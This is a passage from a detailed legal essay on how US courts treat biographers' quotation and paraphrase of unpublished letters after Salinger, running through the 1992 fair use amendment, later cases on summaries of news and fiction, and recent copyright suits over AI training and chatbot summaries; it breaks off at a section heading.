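Leval still held that 41 of the 132 passages were not fair use, because *Salinger* bound him. He wrote that he would otherwise have found the book as a whole fair. He refused to stop its sale, reasoning that damages could compensate New Era while an injunction would deprive the public of a valuable study.

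Miner, who had decided *Salinger* with Newman, wrote the majority opinion in the Second Circuit's *New Era Publications International, ApS v. Henry Holt and Co* (1989). He called Leval's distinction "unnecessary and unwarranted". In Miner's view, a biography counts as criticism, scholarship or research, so the first fair use factor favours its publisher, and a judge need not ask why the biographer used each quotation. The second factor favours the owner when the writing is unpublished, and Miner noted that in such cases it "has yet to be applied in favor of an infringer".

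Miner would also have granted the injunction if New Era had sued sooner. The church had known since 1986 that Holt planned an American edition, but New Era went to court only after Holt had printed 12,000 copies. The court refused the injunction because of laches, an unreasonable delay that harms the other side.

Chief Judge James Oakes agreed with that result but thought the majority should have stopped there. Its comments on fair use could be seen as dictum, meaning remarks that are unnecessary to the decision and don't bind later courts. Oakes had worried that *Salinger*, if judges took it literally in a different setting, might "come back to haunt us", and he thought it now had.

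Oakes would have found most of the quotations fair. Miller had quoted only a very small part of the Asian diaries, which ran to 46,299 words. Oakes also suggested that concern for a living author's privacy might explain *Salinger*, which would make it a poor guide when the author is dead. Newman had already rejected that explanation in a lecture.

### What Newman said he had meant

Holt had won, but it asked the full court to rehear the case because of what Miner had written about fair use. Only five of the twelve active judges voted to rehear it. Newman and Miner each wrote an opinion about the refusal in the Second Circuit's *New Era Publications International, ApS v. Henry Holt, Co* (1989), and three colleagues joined each opinion.

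To reassure authors and publishers, Newman wrote that no earlier ruling had rejected the distinction between copying unpublished expression to enliven prose and copying it to report a fact accurately. He thought the distinction was valid and that a writer could copy modest amounts to report facts accurately.

He also corrected his own sentence about injunctions, explaining that by "deserves to be enjoined" he had meant that the biographer "deserves to be found liable for infringement". Nobody in *Salinger* had disputed the remedy, because Random House only had to delete passages from galley proofs. That account understates the injunction's effect, since the book was already printed when Leval ruled and that version never appeared.

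Miner doubted that judges were the right people to decide whether a writer had quoted to prove a point or to enliven the text, and he expected writers to claim the first purpose when they had the second. But he accepted that copying small amounts of unpublished expression could be fair use, even if done only to enliven the text. He agreed that courts need not grant an injunction whenever they find infringement, and he proposed adding "under ordinary circumstances" to his earlier opinion.

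The two judges who decided *Salinger* therefore agreed that biographers could sometimes quote unpublished letters. They disagreed about whether a good reason for quoting should count in a biographer's favor. That disagreement matters most to a biographer who needs to quote more than a few phrases.

### Alarm among publishers and historians

Reuter (1989), writing for the book trade in *'Salinger' Haunts Ruling on Hubbard Biography*, highlighted Oakes's warning that injunctions would discourage critical biographies of powerful people. Newman recognised that even dictum could have this effect. Many important books sell few copies, so a publisher may cut a lawful passage because it cannot afford to defend it. Leval wrote in 1990 that publishers had become reluctant to pay advances for biographies and histories that depended on unpublished letters.

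Leval had the same problem with that article, *Toward a Fair Use Standard*. His two trial opinions had quoted heavily from Salinger and Hubbard, and he wanted to reuse some of those examples. According to R Street's *Google Books is good for everybody*, he deleted them because he could not be sure that quoting his own opinions would be fair use.

Leval also argued more broadly in the article that the justification for copying depends mainly on whether the use is transformative, meaning that it uses the original in a different way or for a different purpose. Quoting a letter to expose its author's character can be transformative, but quoting it because it reads well usually is not. His test generalized the distinction Miner had rejected. The Supreme Court adopted the idea in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman".

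In his own article, *Not the End of History*, Newman presented his later views as a clarification of *Salinger*, but Leval thought he had "retreated substantially" from it. Leval seems to be right. In 1987, Newman wrote that biographers have no inherent right to copy the "accuracy" of a letter writer's expression, but two years later he defended some copying for the sake of accuracy.

### How Richard Wright's biographer won

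The next biographer whose case reached the Second Circuit was Margaret Walker, who had known her subject, the novelist Richard Wright, author of *Native Son*. In 1984 Walker's publisher asked Wright's widow, Ellen, for permission to use large portions of his writings, and she refused. Walker rewrote parts of the manuscript to use less of his work, much as Hamilton had done, and Warner Books published the biography in 1988. Ellen Wright sued the next year.

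By the time of the appeal in the Second Circuit's *Wright v. Warner Books, Inc* (1991), the copyright dispute had narrowed to six letters that Wright had sent to Walker and ten entries from his journals. Judge Thomas Meskill, who had joined Miner's opinion in the Hubbard case, first separated expression from fact:

| Source | How Walker used it | Passages | Passages treated as protected expression |
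|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | Paraphrase | 14 | 3 |
| Letters | Quotation | 10 | 4 |
| Letters | Paraphrase | 5 | 0 |

The six unprotected quotations were about everyday matters. Wright asked for newspaper clippings about a murder in one and discussed how much money Walker would need to visit New York in another. The five paraphrases of letters conveyed only facts and ideas. Meskill called the three protected journal paraphrases "borderline expression" and found that even these did not borrow Wright's figurative language in the way the court had condemned in *Salinger*.

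Meskill's approach is closer to Leval's sorting of the Salinger letters than to Newman's method, because Meskill cleared most of the paraphrases as reports of fact. But Walker's paraphrases were also easier to clear, since nearly all those from the journals were one to three sentences long and she copied nothing like the Chaplin scene. *Wright* shows that a biographer can safely paraphrase the facts in a letter, but it leaves largely unsettled how a court should treat a long, expressive passage built from facts.

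Meskill then considered the four fair use factors. The first favoured Walker because the biography was a work of scholarship. Ellen Wright argued that Walker had acted in bad faith by using the letters without permission. Meskill answered that Richard Wright had sent the letters to Walker, who was entitled to keep them, whereas *The Nation* had knowingly used a stolen manuscript.

The second factor favoured Ellen Wright. The trial judge had thought otherwise because Walker paraphrased more than she quoted, the paraphrases were factual, and Richard Wright was dead and had no privacy left to protect. Meskill held that none of these reasons affects the second factor, which concerns only the nature of the original work. Rewording an unpublished text therefore doesn't help a copier on this factor, although it may reduce the amount of expression taken.

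The third factor, the amount taken, favoured Walker. The trial judge had found that she used no more than one percent of the letters and journals together. The Second Circuit accepted that the share might be higher for the letters alone, but still thought it very small. The most expressive passage was a 55-word quotation about the art of writing. The protected material filled at most two pages of the biography, far less than Hamilton had taken by Newman's count. It also did not "make the book worth reading", as Newman had said Salinger's letters did for Hamilton's biography.

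The court also treated market harm more sceptically than it had in *Salinger*, where the author's right to change his mind was enough to give the letters a potential market. Ellen Wright had a firmer plan than Salinger, since she and two co-editors had agreed with Harper & Row in 1969 to publish a collection of Richard Wright's letters. But more than twenty years had passed, and the novelist Ralph Ellison had refused to hand over letters that she considered important. Meskill thought publication was highly improbable, and that Walker's brief extracts would not harm the collection even if it appeared.

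Three factors therefore outweighed the unpublished status of the letters and journals, and Walker won. The court also called the use *de minimis*, which is confusing after a full fair use analysis, because copying too trivial to infringe needs no defence. The fair use reasoning is more useful to later biographers.

The ruling also bears on a question that *Salinger* left to the trial court. Walker had read the journals at Yale under a research agreement, and Ellen Wright claimed that using them in the book breached it. The appeals court disagreed because it did not consider Walker's limited scholarly use the kind of publication the agreement restricted. The decision gives some support to researchers who sign similar forms, although the wording of each form still matters.

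Historians welcomed the result in *Wright* but worried about the reasoning, because the court had treated even rather ordinary sentences as borderline expression. The historian Michael Les Benedict was more hopeful. In the American Historical Association's Perspectives (1992), he argued that the trial judge's approach would have helped only writers who quoted mundane material, while the appeals court had shown that a good purpose and a small amount of copying could outweigh unpublished status. He added that much would depend on whether lawyers noticed this. BYU's *unpublished works*, a university copyright guide, now interprets *Wright* as he hoped, saying the case clarified that using unpublished writing is not automatically infringement.

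### What Congress changed in 1992

Without waiting for the courts, historians and publishers asked Congress to make clear that fair use applies to unpublished writing. Subcommittees of the House and Senate held a joint hearing in July 1990. The original bills would have expressly extended fair use to works "whether published or unpublished".

Software companies objected because they kept their source code unpublished and feared the change would help competitors who copied it. On the other side, one submission to Congress pointed out that the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives unpublished works no special status.

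Congress settled on a narrower sentence in October 1992 and added it to the end of section 107. Under that sentence, unpublished status "shall not itself bar a finding of fair use" if the court has considered all four factors (quoted in Langvardt and Langvardt, 2011, *Caught in the Copyright Rye*).

Read literally, Congress's 1992 amendment to the fair use statute contradicts very little in *Salinger*. Newman had never held that unpublished status alone defeats fair use, and he had considered all four factors. But he had also started from a presumption of complete protection, and after the Hubbard case many lawyers treated that presumption as close to absolute. Congress ruled out an absolute presumption, so a court must now seriously consider whether a strong purpose or a small amount of copying outweighs unpublished status, as Meskill had done the year before.

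Congress did not treat published and unpublished works the same, and the Supreme Court's statement in *Harper & Row* that fair use is "narrower" for unpublished work remains good law. The amendment does not change when a paraphrase copies protected expression or how a court should measure the amount taken. It also did not reverse the result in *Salinger*. Hamilton could easily lose under the amended statute if a court accepted Newman's count, because he took a large share of many letters, often for little reason beyond their wit.

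Leval still thinks *Harper & Row* went too far on this point. According to Tushnet's notes on one of his talks, *Keynote Address* (2015), Leval argued that a rule against quoting unpublished work may make sense when a magazine scoops a forthcoming book, but not when the owner wants to hide something. He imagined letters in which Ford promised Nixon a pardon in return for resigning. The amended statute would give a historian a good argument for quoting key sentences from such letters, but a weaker one for printing them whole.

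### When can a court stop a book?

In the 1980s, a copyright owner who showed that infringement was likely could usually get an injunction. As Leval noted in the Hubbard case, courts presumed that infringement caused harm that money could not repair, because damages are hard to prove. So once Newman had rejected the fair use defence in *Salinger*, there was little left to prevent an injunction.

The rule on injunctions changed after a lawsuit over a novel. In 2009, Fredrik Colting planned to publish *60 Years Later: Coming Through the Rye* in the United States. It features Holden Caulfield, the teenager from *The Catcher in the Rye*, as an old man. Salinger sued, and a trial judge rejected Colting's fair use defence and blocked the book.

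In *Salinger v. Colting* (2010), the Second Circuit agreed with the trial judge that the fair use defence would probably fail, but it set the injunction aside because the judge had presumed irreparable harm. The Supreme Court had rejected automatic injunctions in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, and the Second Circuit held that the same principles apply to copyright.

A copyright owner who wants a preliminary injunction in the Second Circuit must now show, besides a likely win, that irreparable harm is likely without an injunction. The judge must then compare the hardship to each side and make sure that an injunction would not harm the public interest. Leval and Oakes had wanted to ask similar questions about the Hubbard biography, where they thought damages would be enough.

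Under the new test, an author who never wanted to publish their letters can argue that no later payment will make the letters private again. That is a stronger claim of irreparable harm than a novelist has over an unauthorised sequel, so Salinger might still have won his injunction against Hamilton's book. But the judge would have had to weigh the loss of a finished biography, and could perhaps have ordered Random House to remove only the longest and most expressive passages.

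Langvardt and Langvardt support this approach because injunctions against books restrict speech, but they think the court was wrong to reject Colting's fair use defence. A publisher that loses on fair use may now face damages instead of a ban, although damages alone may deter a small publisher from taking the risk.

### How much unpublished status counts now

Courts still follow the approach in *Wright*, under which unpublished status favours the owner but other factors can outweigh it. In *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004), a critic had posted reports online that quoted a company's confidential training manual. The Second Circuit agreed that the second factor favoured the company because the manual was unpublished. It still refused an injunction, mainly because the critic had quoted the manual to criticise it.

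A work's unpublished status matters less if its owner has already shared the contents. In *Swatch v. Bloomberg* (2014), Bloomberg had distributed a recording of Swatch's conference call with financial analysts. The recording was legally unpublished, but Swatch had invited the analysts to listen, so the Second Circuit found that the second factor favoured Bloomberg. This reasoning would probably not have helped Hamilton, because Salinger had written to a few individuals and the libraries that held his letters restricted their use.

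A writer can even copy an unpublished work in full if the purpose is different enough. The blog post *second circuit fair use doctrine* (2011) reports on *Hollander v. Steinberg*, in which an author sued an opponent for filing the author's complete essays in a lawsuit. The author said the essays were unpublished, but the Second Circuit applied fair use to the filing in a summary order, which does not bind later courts.

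A work's unpublished status matters only if the court reaches fair use. Lynne Freeman's novel was unpublished when she sued over the *Crave* series, but that did not help her, because the judge found no substantial similarity and so did not need to consider fair use.

The second factor has also come up in lawsuits over AI training, where developers stress that the works are published. In its September 2026 brief against book authors, OpenAI (2026) argues that publication favours fair use and quotes Leval's remark from the Google case that the factor has "rarely played a significant role". OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed the same day against news publishers, describes their articles as "published, highly factual works". The memorandum also cites *Wright* to argue that lost sales count against fair use only if they result from copying expression.

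Publication removes one of the owner's arguments, but the second fair-use factor may still favour the owner. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a case about training on published books, the District Court found that this factor favoured the authors but still held that the training was fair use.

The OpenAI and Meta cases concern published works, as does *Bartz v. Anthropic*, another 2025 ruling on training with books, so they do not show how a court would treat a model trained on private letters or a leaked manuscript. The developer could not argue that the material was already published, and the letter writer could invoke the right of first publication. But training alone does not show the letters to readers. The writer's claim would be much closer to Salinger's if the model quoted or closely paraphrased the letters for its users.

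## How have later courts judged paraphrases and summaries of text?

Later courts have agreed with Newman that a writer can infringe a text without repeating its words, but they mostly take their method of comparing texts from cases other than *Salinger*. The outcome depends heavily on the kind of text being paraphrased or summarized. A summary in new words usually doesn't infringe if the original reports facts, but a detailed summary of a story can infringe whatever words it uses.

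### Leval applies the ruling that reversed him

Six months after the appeals court reversed him, Leval (1987) considered another request to stop a biography, in *Craft v. Kobler*. John Kobler had written *Firebird*, a popular biography of the composer Igor Stravinsky. Robert Craft, Stravinsky's assistant for the composer's last twenty years, had written or co-written about fifteen books on him. Stravinsky had left Craft the copyright in his own contributions to them. Kobler quoted often from these books, which, unlike Salinger's letters, were already published.

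Craft's lawyers listed 230 passages of the biography beside the originals, then cut the list to 167. Leval marked the passages with letters, much as he had marked the list in *Salinger* with colours. A meant that Kobler had taken only facts, B only ideas, and C the words of someone other than Stravinsky or Craft. D marked direct quotations, and E marked paraphrases close enough to infringe. This time he attached the marked list to his opinion, so that readers could check his ruling on every passage.

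Leval based his decision on 89 infringing passages: 79 contained quotations and 10 were close paraphrases. He cited both *Salinger* opinions for the rule that a paraphrase infringes if, despite the changes, it "appropriates the craft of authorship of the original". This rule is a little more helpful than Newman's remark about tracking the original closely because it directs judges to something the author made, but it leaves open how much of that a copier may take.

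Leval also pointed out a conflict that Newman had not resolved. In *Salinger*, the Second Circuit had treated a narrative as a close paraphrase partly because it told events in the original's order. But in *Hoehling*, the case about the *Hindenburg*, the same court had quoted Learned Hand's view that nobody can own the order in which they present facts. Leval applied Newman's rule on close paraphrase, but avoided choosing between the two decisions by giving Kobler the benefit of the doubt on passages that followed the original's order.

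On fair use, Leval read *Salinger* narrowly. Kobler argued that a biographer of a good writer needs to quote him to show how well he wrote. Newman's remarks about settling for "pedestrian" sentences seem to rule that out, and Leval joked that biographers would be left simply saying that their subject could write. He concluded that Newman had meant only unpublished writing. That reading is generous, since Newman had not expressly limited his remarks that way.

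Leval gave three examples of quotations that were probably fair. In one, Kobler quoted a 45-word sentence from a book of conversations to suggest that Craft had written words attributed to Stravinsky. The argument depended on style, so Kobler could not have made it without quoting. Most of his borrowings were harder to justify. For example, he used Stravinsky's description of the composer Manuel de Falla, "as modest and withdrawn as an oyster", mainly because it was livelier than his own description was likely to be.

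Kobler and his publisher replied that they had taken a tiny share of Craft's and Stravinsky's writings, which totaled more than two million words. The infringing passages came to about 3,500 words, less than 0.2% of that total. Leval gave more weight to the fact that they made up about 3% of the biography and were its most entertaining part. He granted a preliminary injunction, but noted that Kobler might only have to revise the book.

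*Craft* is the most direct application of *Salinger* to another biography, but it adds little on paraphrase because nearly nine-tenths of the infringing passages contained quotations. It does show that a biographer who borrows too freely can infringe even when the source lacks the protection given to unpublished writing.

### A guide that retold eight episodes

In 1990, Publications International published a 128-page guide to the television drama *Twin Peaks*. The guide had chapters on the actors, the music and the setting, but one chapter retold the first eight episodes over 46 pages. The owner of the series sued, and the appeal was decided in *Twin Peaks Productions, Inc. v. Publications International, Ltd.* (Newman, 1993).

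Newman decided substantial similarity before turning to fair use, which he had not done in *Salinger*. The publisher admitted to copying 89 lines of dialogue, and Newman held that this was enough to establish substantial similarity. He added that the plot chapter would support the same finding even without the quotations, because it gave "every intricate plot twist" and every element of character development in their original order.

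Newman printed excerpts from the guide's summary of the first episode. In one, the investigators enter an abandoned rail car and find a necklace with half a golden heart on a mound of dirt, next to a message apparently written in blood. The guide then describes a young man with a motorbike who is holding the other half. The excerpts made up less than half of the summary of that one episode.

The trial judge had considered only the copied wording. The quotations already supported the result, so Newman's comments on the plot gave a second reason for it. The plot summary mattered more to fair use, because Newman had to decide whether the law gives special treatment to an abridgment, a shortened version that retells a work's protected content.

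In *Gyles v. Wilcox* (1740), an English court suggested that a genuine abridgment was lawful if the abridger had used some learning and judgment. Justice Joseph Story said much the same in *Folsom v. Marsh*, the case about Washington's letters. But the current US Copyright Act lists abridgments among derivative works, which are new versions that only the copyright owner may authorise. Newman concluded that an abridgment will probably infringe unless fair use excuses it.

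A short plot summary is different. Newman discussed a 1911 case in which a court refused to stop a book of opera stories, because its few lines on each opera gave readers only a "vague, fragmentary and superficial idea" of the story. He also accepted that critics need to describe a plot before discussing it. The opera stories and the 46-page chapter differ so much that a reviewer cannot tell from them whether, say, two detailed pages on one episode would be safe.

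Newman agreed that the guide was a work of comment, and he did not hold its subject, popular television, against it. But the plot chapter went much further than any comment required. He found market harm "a fairly close question", but thought that someone who had missed an episode might read the guide instead of renting the tape. The owner had also licensed two other *Twin Peaks* books. The publisher argued that the series was so popular that its plot had become a fact anyone could report. Newman rejected this argument because a story is still invented, however popular it becomes.

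The court upheld the ban on the book and damages of $120,000. In the copyright analysis, Newman cited *Salinger* only for the point that a publisher can serve the public while trying to make a profit. He probably did not need it for the comparison, because the main difficulty in *Salinger* was separating Salinger's expression from the facts of his life, and Laura Palmer is a fictional character.

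### Business news in translation

The Second Circuit faced that difficulty again when the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei sued Comline, which sold English "abstracts" of business news. Comline published about 17,000 abstracts in 1997, roughly a third of them from Nikkei sources. Its staff took about 36 minutes to turn an article into an abstract. Judge John Walker, whose 1999 opinion appears in Syfert's *Nihon Keizai Shimbun, Inc. v. Comline Bus. Data, Inc*, described the abstracts, "less charitably," as "rough translations".

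Counting copied words would not have revealed Comline's copying, because a translator replaces almost every word of the original. Comline admitted working from Nikkei's articles but argued that it had taken only the facts. Walker applied the more discerning observer test, in which the court sets aside the facts and compares what remains. Like Newman in *Salinger*, he relied on *Wainwright*, the case about brokers' reports.

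The trial judge had found that all 22 abstracts in dispute infringed. After making its own comparison, the appeals court agreed about 20 of them:

| Abstracts | Material used | Structure and wording | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of the 22 | On average, about two-thirds of the protected material | Followed the article sentence by sentence | Infringed |
| One exception | Nearly all the facts | New arrangement, sentences and phrasing | Did not infringe |
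| The other exception | One paragraph out of six, about 20% of the article | Much the same as the original | Did not infringe, but "a close call" |

The first exception shows how to summarise a news article lawfully. Comline's writer used nearly everything the article reported, but reorganised it from scratch. The second shows that a close copy of part of a factual article may be too short to infringe. Walker warned that 20% is not a safe limit for every text, because the amount of copying that matters depends on its quality. His two extremes were a direct quotation from fiction and a paraphrase of a collection of facts. When a text mixes protected and unprotected material, a plaintiff must show more copying than when the whole text is original.

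Walker did not print the articles or the abstracts, so readers cannot see how much rearrangement was enough for the first exception. He still gave summary writers more guidance than *Salinger* did by explaining what kind of rewriting was enough.

Comline also argued that its copying was trivial because the 20 articles were a tiny part of the 90,000 that Nikkei published each year, and the 20 abstracts were a tiny part of Comline's own output. Walker rejected both comparisons. Each article was a separate work with its own protection, and Newman had treated each of Salinger's letters the same way. Nor can a copier excuse an infringing text by pointing to others that do not infringe.

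The fair use defence failed too. Comline's purpose was news reporting, but it had added almost nothing to the articles and was competing with them. In assessing the amount taken, the trial judge had counted the "crucial facts and ideas" in the abstracts against Comline. Walker quoted Newman's opinion in *Salinger* to show that only copied expression counts, which protects the freedom to repeat facts, but he still found that Comline had taken too much expression. The panel also included Meskill, who had cleared most of the factual paraphrases in *Wright v. Warner Books*.

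Nikkei also complained that Comline named it as the source of the abstracts. Walker held that trademark law allows this, because readers need to know where a fact comes from. Newman had been more suspicious of phrases like "Salinger wrote", but Hamilton had used them to introduce close paraphrases, not just to credit a source for facts.

### An encyclopedia of an invented world

*Warner Bros. v. RDR Books* (2008) shows why rearranging fiction gives a copier less protection. Steven Vander Ark, a librarian who ran a Harry Potter fan website, turned the site into an encyclopedia called the *Lexicon*. Its more than 2,400 alphabetical entries described the characters, creatures, spells and places in J. K. Rowling's books. Rowling and Warner Bros. sued the publisher, RDR Books, before the *Lexicon* came out.

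The *Lexicon* was arranged alphabetically, whereas the *Twin Peaks* guide had retold the episodes in order. An entry on a character might combine details from several books, and a reader going from A to Z could not follow the plot. Judge Robert Patterson still found the *Lexicon* substantially similar to Rowling's work. Syfert lists the decision among those that quote Walker's warning against deciding infringement by a simple word count. Patterson thought such a count would be "an insuperable task" in this case.

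Patterson's main reason was that Rowling had invented the information in the entries. The Second Circuit had reasoned the same way in *Castle Rock*, the case about the *Seinfeld* trivia book. The answer to a trivia question about a character is true only because a scriptwriter made it up, even though it looks like a fact. Vander Ark had also copied or closely paraphrased many of Rowling's descriptions.

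Patterson held that the *Lexicon* was not a derivative work, because it reorganised the material for reference instead of retelling the story. He also accepted that a reference guide to the novels has a transformative purpose, but he rejected the fair use defence because Vander Ark had used more of Rowling's expression than such a guide needed. The defence was weaker still for two short companion books by Rowling, which were already reference works about her invented world.

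Patterson blocked the book's publication and awarded $6,750 in damages. RDR published a revised version a few months later. The case therefore leaves room for unauthorised guides to fiction, as long as the writer keeps the borrowing in proportion to what readers need to look up. An index of where each character appears would be much safer than an entry that repeats the character's best descriptions.

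### Legal headnotes turned into questions

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* concerns legal summaries, which are much more factual than fantasy novels. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Nobody owns the text of the opinions. Ross was developing a rival search tool and asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused.

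Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from LegalEase, a company whose writers used Westlaw headnotes to frame legal questions and paired each question with good and bad answers from judicial opinions. Ross trained its tool on the memos. The finished tool only returned passages from opinions, so the dispute is about the memos, whereas the chatbot rulings concern what an AI system wrote for its users.

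In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Bibas (2025) reversed his earlier decision to let a jury decide whether the headnotes were original. He had thought that originality depended on how much a headnote overlapped with the opinion, but now he compared an editor to a sculptor. A sculptor can own the copyright in a sculpture made by choosing what to cut from a block of marble, even though the block itself has none. By this reasoning, even a headnote that quotes an opinion word for word is original, because an editor chose those words from a much longer text.

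Comparing a headnote editor to a sculptor seems to justify too much copyright protection. A sculptor can carve many different figures from one block, while an editor looking for the sentence that states a court's ruling may find only one or two candidates. But the Supreme Court requires very little creativity for copyright, and many headnotes combine or explain parts of an opinion instead of repeating them.

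Bibas was much more careful about similarity. The actual headnotes and questions were under seal, so he made up an example from the *Feist* opinion. The Supreme Court explained there that a work is original if its author created it independently, rather than copied it, and it has at least a little creativity. Bibas's invented headnote was a shorter version of this, and his question was whether originality has that meaning. The question and the headnote share thirteen words in a row. Most of those words also appear in the opinion, so the editor's contribution is mainly the trimming.

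Bibas therefore compared the question, headnote and opinion with one another. He treated a question that was closer to the headnote than to the opinion as strong evidence that the memo's writer had used the headnote. He also held that the less protected expression a text contains, the closer a copy must be to count as substantially similar. He described this as the idea behind the Second Circuit's "more discerning observer" test, and declined to adopt the Ninth Circuit's stricter requirement that the texts be virtually identical. Because the test depends on how an ordinary user would see the texts, and judges use Westlaw, he felt able to apply it himself.

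Thomson Reuters accused Ross of infringing 21,787 headnotes. Bibas ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 of them, where the question very closely followed the wording of the headnote but not that of the opinion. He left the rest for trial, including headnotes that repeated an opinion word for word. He considered those headnotes original, but a question that matched one of them would match the opinion just as well. He did not cite *Salinger* in his reasoning on originality and similarity, and he did not need to decide whether a looser paraphrase of a headnote would infringe.

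Bibas also rejected Ross's fair use defence. According to the law firm Finnegan, he called Westlaw's material "not that creative", which helped Ross on the second fair use factor. But Ross had used the headnotes to build a competitor that did much the same job as Westlaw, and Bibas did not consider that use transformative.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed his ruling on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the headnotes "possess a creative spark" and that Ross's use of them was not fair. The court called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case", despite its connection with AI.

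Westlaw's rules for its editors show why originality was hard to judge. Editors must keep each headnote under 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's own language, which leaves them few choices. But they must also give enough context for readers who have not read the opinion, and there may be several ways to do that.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* records that Ross had asked the Third Circuit to decide whether "a short quote or paraphrase of a judicial holding" is copyrightable. The court answered yes, at least for these headnotes. It did not have to review how similar the questions were to the headnotes, because Bibas had referred only originality and fair use to it and Ross did not dispute the copying on appeal. The decision therefore supports copyright in short factual texts but gives little guidance on how far someone has to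 reword them.

Critics think the court protected too much. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under this doctrine, if there are only a few ways to express an idea, copyright does not protect any of them, because protecting the words would in effect protect the idea. The objection is stronger for a headnote that states one rule in one plain sentence than for one that combines several parts of a long opinion.

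Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The request appears to be undecided as of early December 2026. If the ruling stands, publishers of short factual texts will find it fairly easy to show that they own a copyright, but they may still lose on similarity unless the copy follows their wording very closely.

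### Why summaries of stories are riskier

Suppose a writer summarises a text like this: "The captain found that the passenger in cabin nine was her brother, whom she had buried ten years earlier. She locked him in, turned the ship round and told the crew that the engine had failed." If the text was a newspaper report, the summary repeats only facts, which the reporter does not own. If it was a short story, the author invented the brother, the locked door and the lie about the engine. Two sentences might still be general enough to be safe under Hand's reasoning in *Nichols*. But a ten-page summary that includes every turn of the plot will probably infringe, even if it copies no phrases from the story.

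Rewording therefore helps someone who summarises news more than someone who summarises fiction. Once a court sets aside the facts in a news article, mostly phrasing, emphasis and arrangement remain, and a good writer can replace all of these, as Comline did in its one properly rewritten abstract. A detailed plot summary has hardly any facts to set aside. Rearranging the material does not help either, as Vander Ark found, because the summary still contains the invented details.

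Harm to sales does not explain why a summary of a business article can be lawful while a plot summary of a novel can infringe. The lawful summary could easily reduce its source's sales more than the infringing one does, but only losses from copied expression count.

Salinger's letters mix fact and fiction. Most of the events in them happened, but the Chaplin scene is a short piece of fiction, and Hamilton's paraphrase of it failed for much the same reason as the *Twin Peaks* chapter. A writer who summarises a memoir, a column or a long magazine article may have to treat some paragraphs differently from others.

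The order of facts remains the hardest question. Under *Hoehling*, nobody owns it, while *Wainwright* and *Comline* protect the way a writer structures factual material. The rulings are easier to reconcile if the level of detail matters. If a company announces a loss, its shares fall and its chairman resigns, any reporter may tell those events in that order. Comline's abstracts matched the articles sentence by sentence, including choices that the events did not dictate, such as which background detail to put beside which announcement. None of these courts has said exactly where protection begins between these two examples.

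## When does a chatbot's summary copy protected expression?

Judges in New York have so far treated chatbot summaries much as earlier judges treated summaries by human writers. In 2025 they dismissed a claim over bulleted summaries of news articles, but they let claims continue over a plot summary of a novel and over answers that repeated news articles almost word for word. None of them decided that a summary infringed, because each was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they make the claim plausible.

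The four main rulings come from the Southern District of New York, the federal trial court where Salinger sued Hamilton:

| Ruling | Outputs in dispute | What the judge did | Reliance on *Salinger* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Investigative Reporting, April 2025 | Short summaries of news articles | Dismissed the claim | No citation in the part on summaries |
| Authors' class action, October 2025 | Summary of a novel and outline of a sequel | Let the claim continue | No mention in published accounts |
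| *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, November 2025 | Copies and close paraphrases of news articles | Let the claim continue | No mention in published accounts |
| Ziff Davis, December 2025 | Copies and paraphrases of online articles | Did not rule on similarity | No citation |

In the first three cases, the judges asked much the same question as Newman but seem to have taken their tests from later cases, so it would be wrong to call any of these rulings an application of *Salinger*.

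### Bulleted summaries of investigative articles

The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom that publishes *Mother Jones* magazine, sued OpenAI and Microsoft over their chatbots, ChatGPT and Copilot. Its complaint described "regurgitations", which repeated its articles word for word or nearly so, and "abridgments", which were detailed summaries, "often in the format of a bulleted list of main points". OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the claim over the abridgments, arguing that they were plainly not substantially similar to the protected parts of the articles.

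Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York agreed in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). He set out the more discerning observer test and relied mainly on *Comline*, the case about English abstracts of Japanese business news. Under *Comline*, a writer who reports the same facts with a different arrangement, sentence structure and phrasing has not taken protected expression. Stein found that the summaries differed from the articles in "style, tone, length, and sentence structure". He dismissed the claim with prejudice, so the Center cannot file it again.

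The result seems right if the summaries gave only the facts, but Stein's reasoning is thin. He treated bullet points and short paragraphs as a different arrangement, but a bulleted list can follow an article step by step, changing only the layout. The one *Comline* abstract that escaped liability because of its new arrangement had reorganised the article from scratch. Stein did not print any of the summaries or discuss whether they kept the order of the articles.

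Stein also compared the works' "total concept and feel, theme", sequence, pace and setting. That list comes from *Williams v. Crichton*, a 1996 case about *Jurassic Park* and children's books on dinosaurs. Pace and setting are useful for comparing adventure stories but are little help in comparing investigative reports. Sequence matters more for news and was central to Newman's method, but Stein made no separate finding about it.

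The law professor Diab (2026), in *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries*, adds that two of the summaries contained long word-for-word extracts. Those two fit poorly with Stein's finding that the phrasing differed, unless the extracts were themselves quotations or made up very little of the articles. Six months later, Stein held that a plaintiff needs only some sufficiently similar outputs for a claim to proceed. Under that approach, the Center could have argued that these two summaries were enough.

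Stein also dismissed the publishers' state-law claims over "hot news", meaning fresh reporting whose value depends on its timing, so the publishers could not use state law in that case to protect facts that copyright doesn't protect. But his ruling on summaries covers only the Center's exhibit. The *New York Times* had also accused the companies of producing "extensive paraphrases and direct quotes" of its articles, and the companies had not asked Stein to dismiss that claim for lack of similarity.

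### A 694-page novel in 580 words

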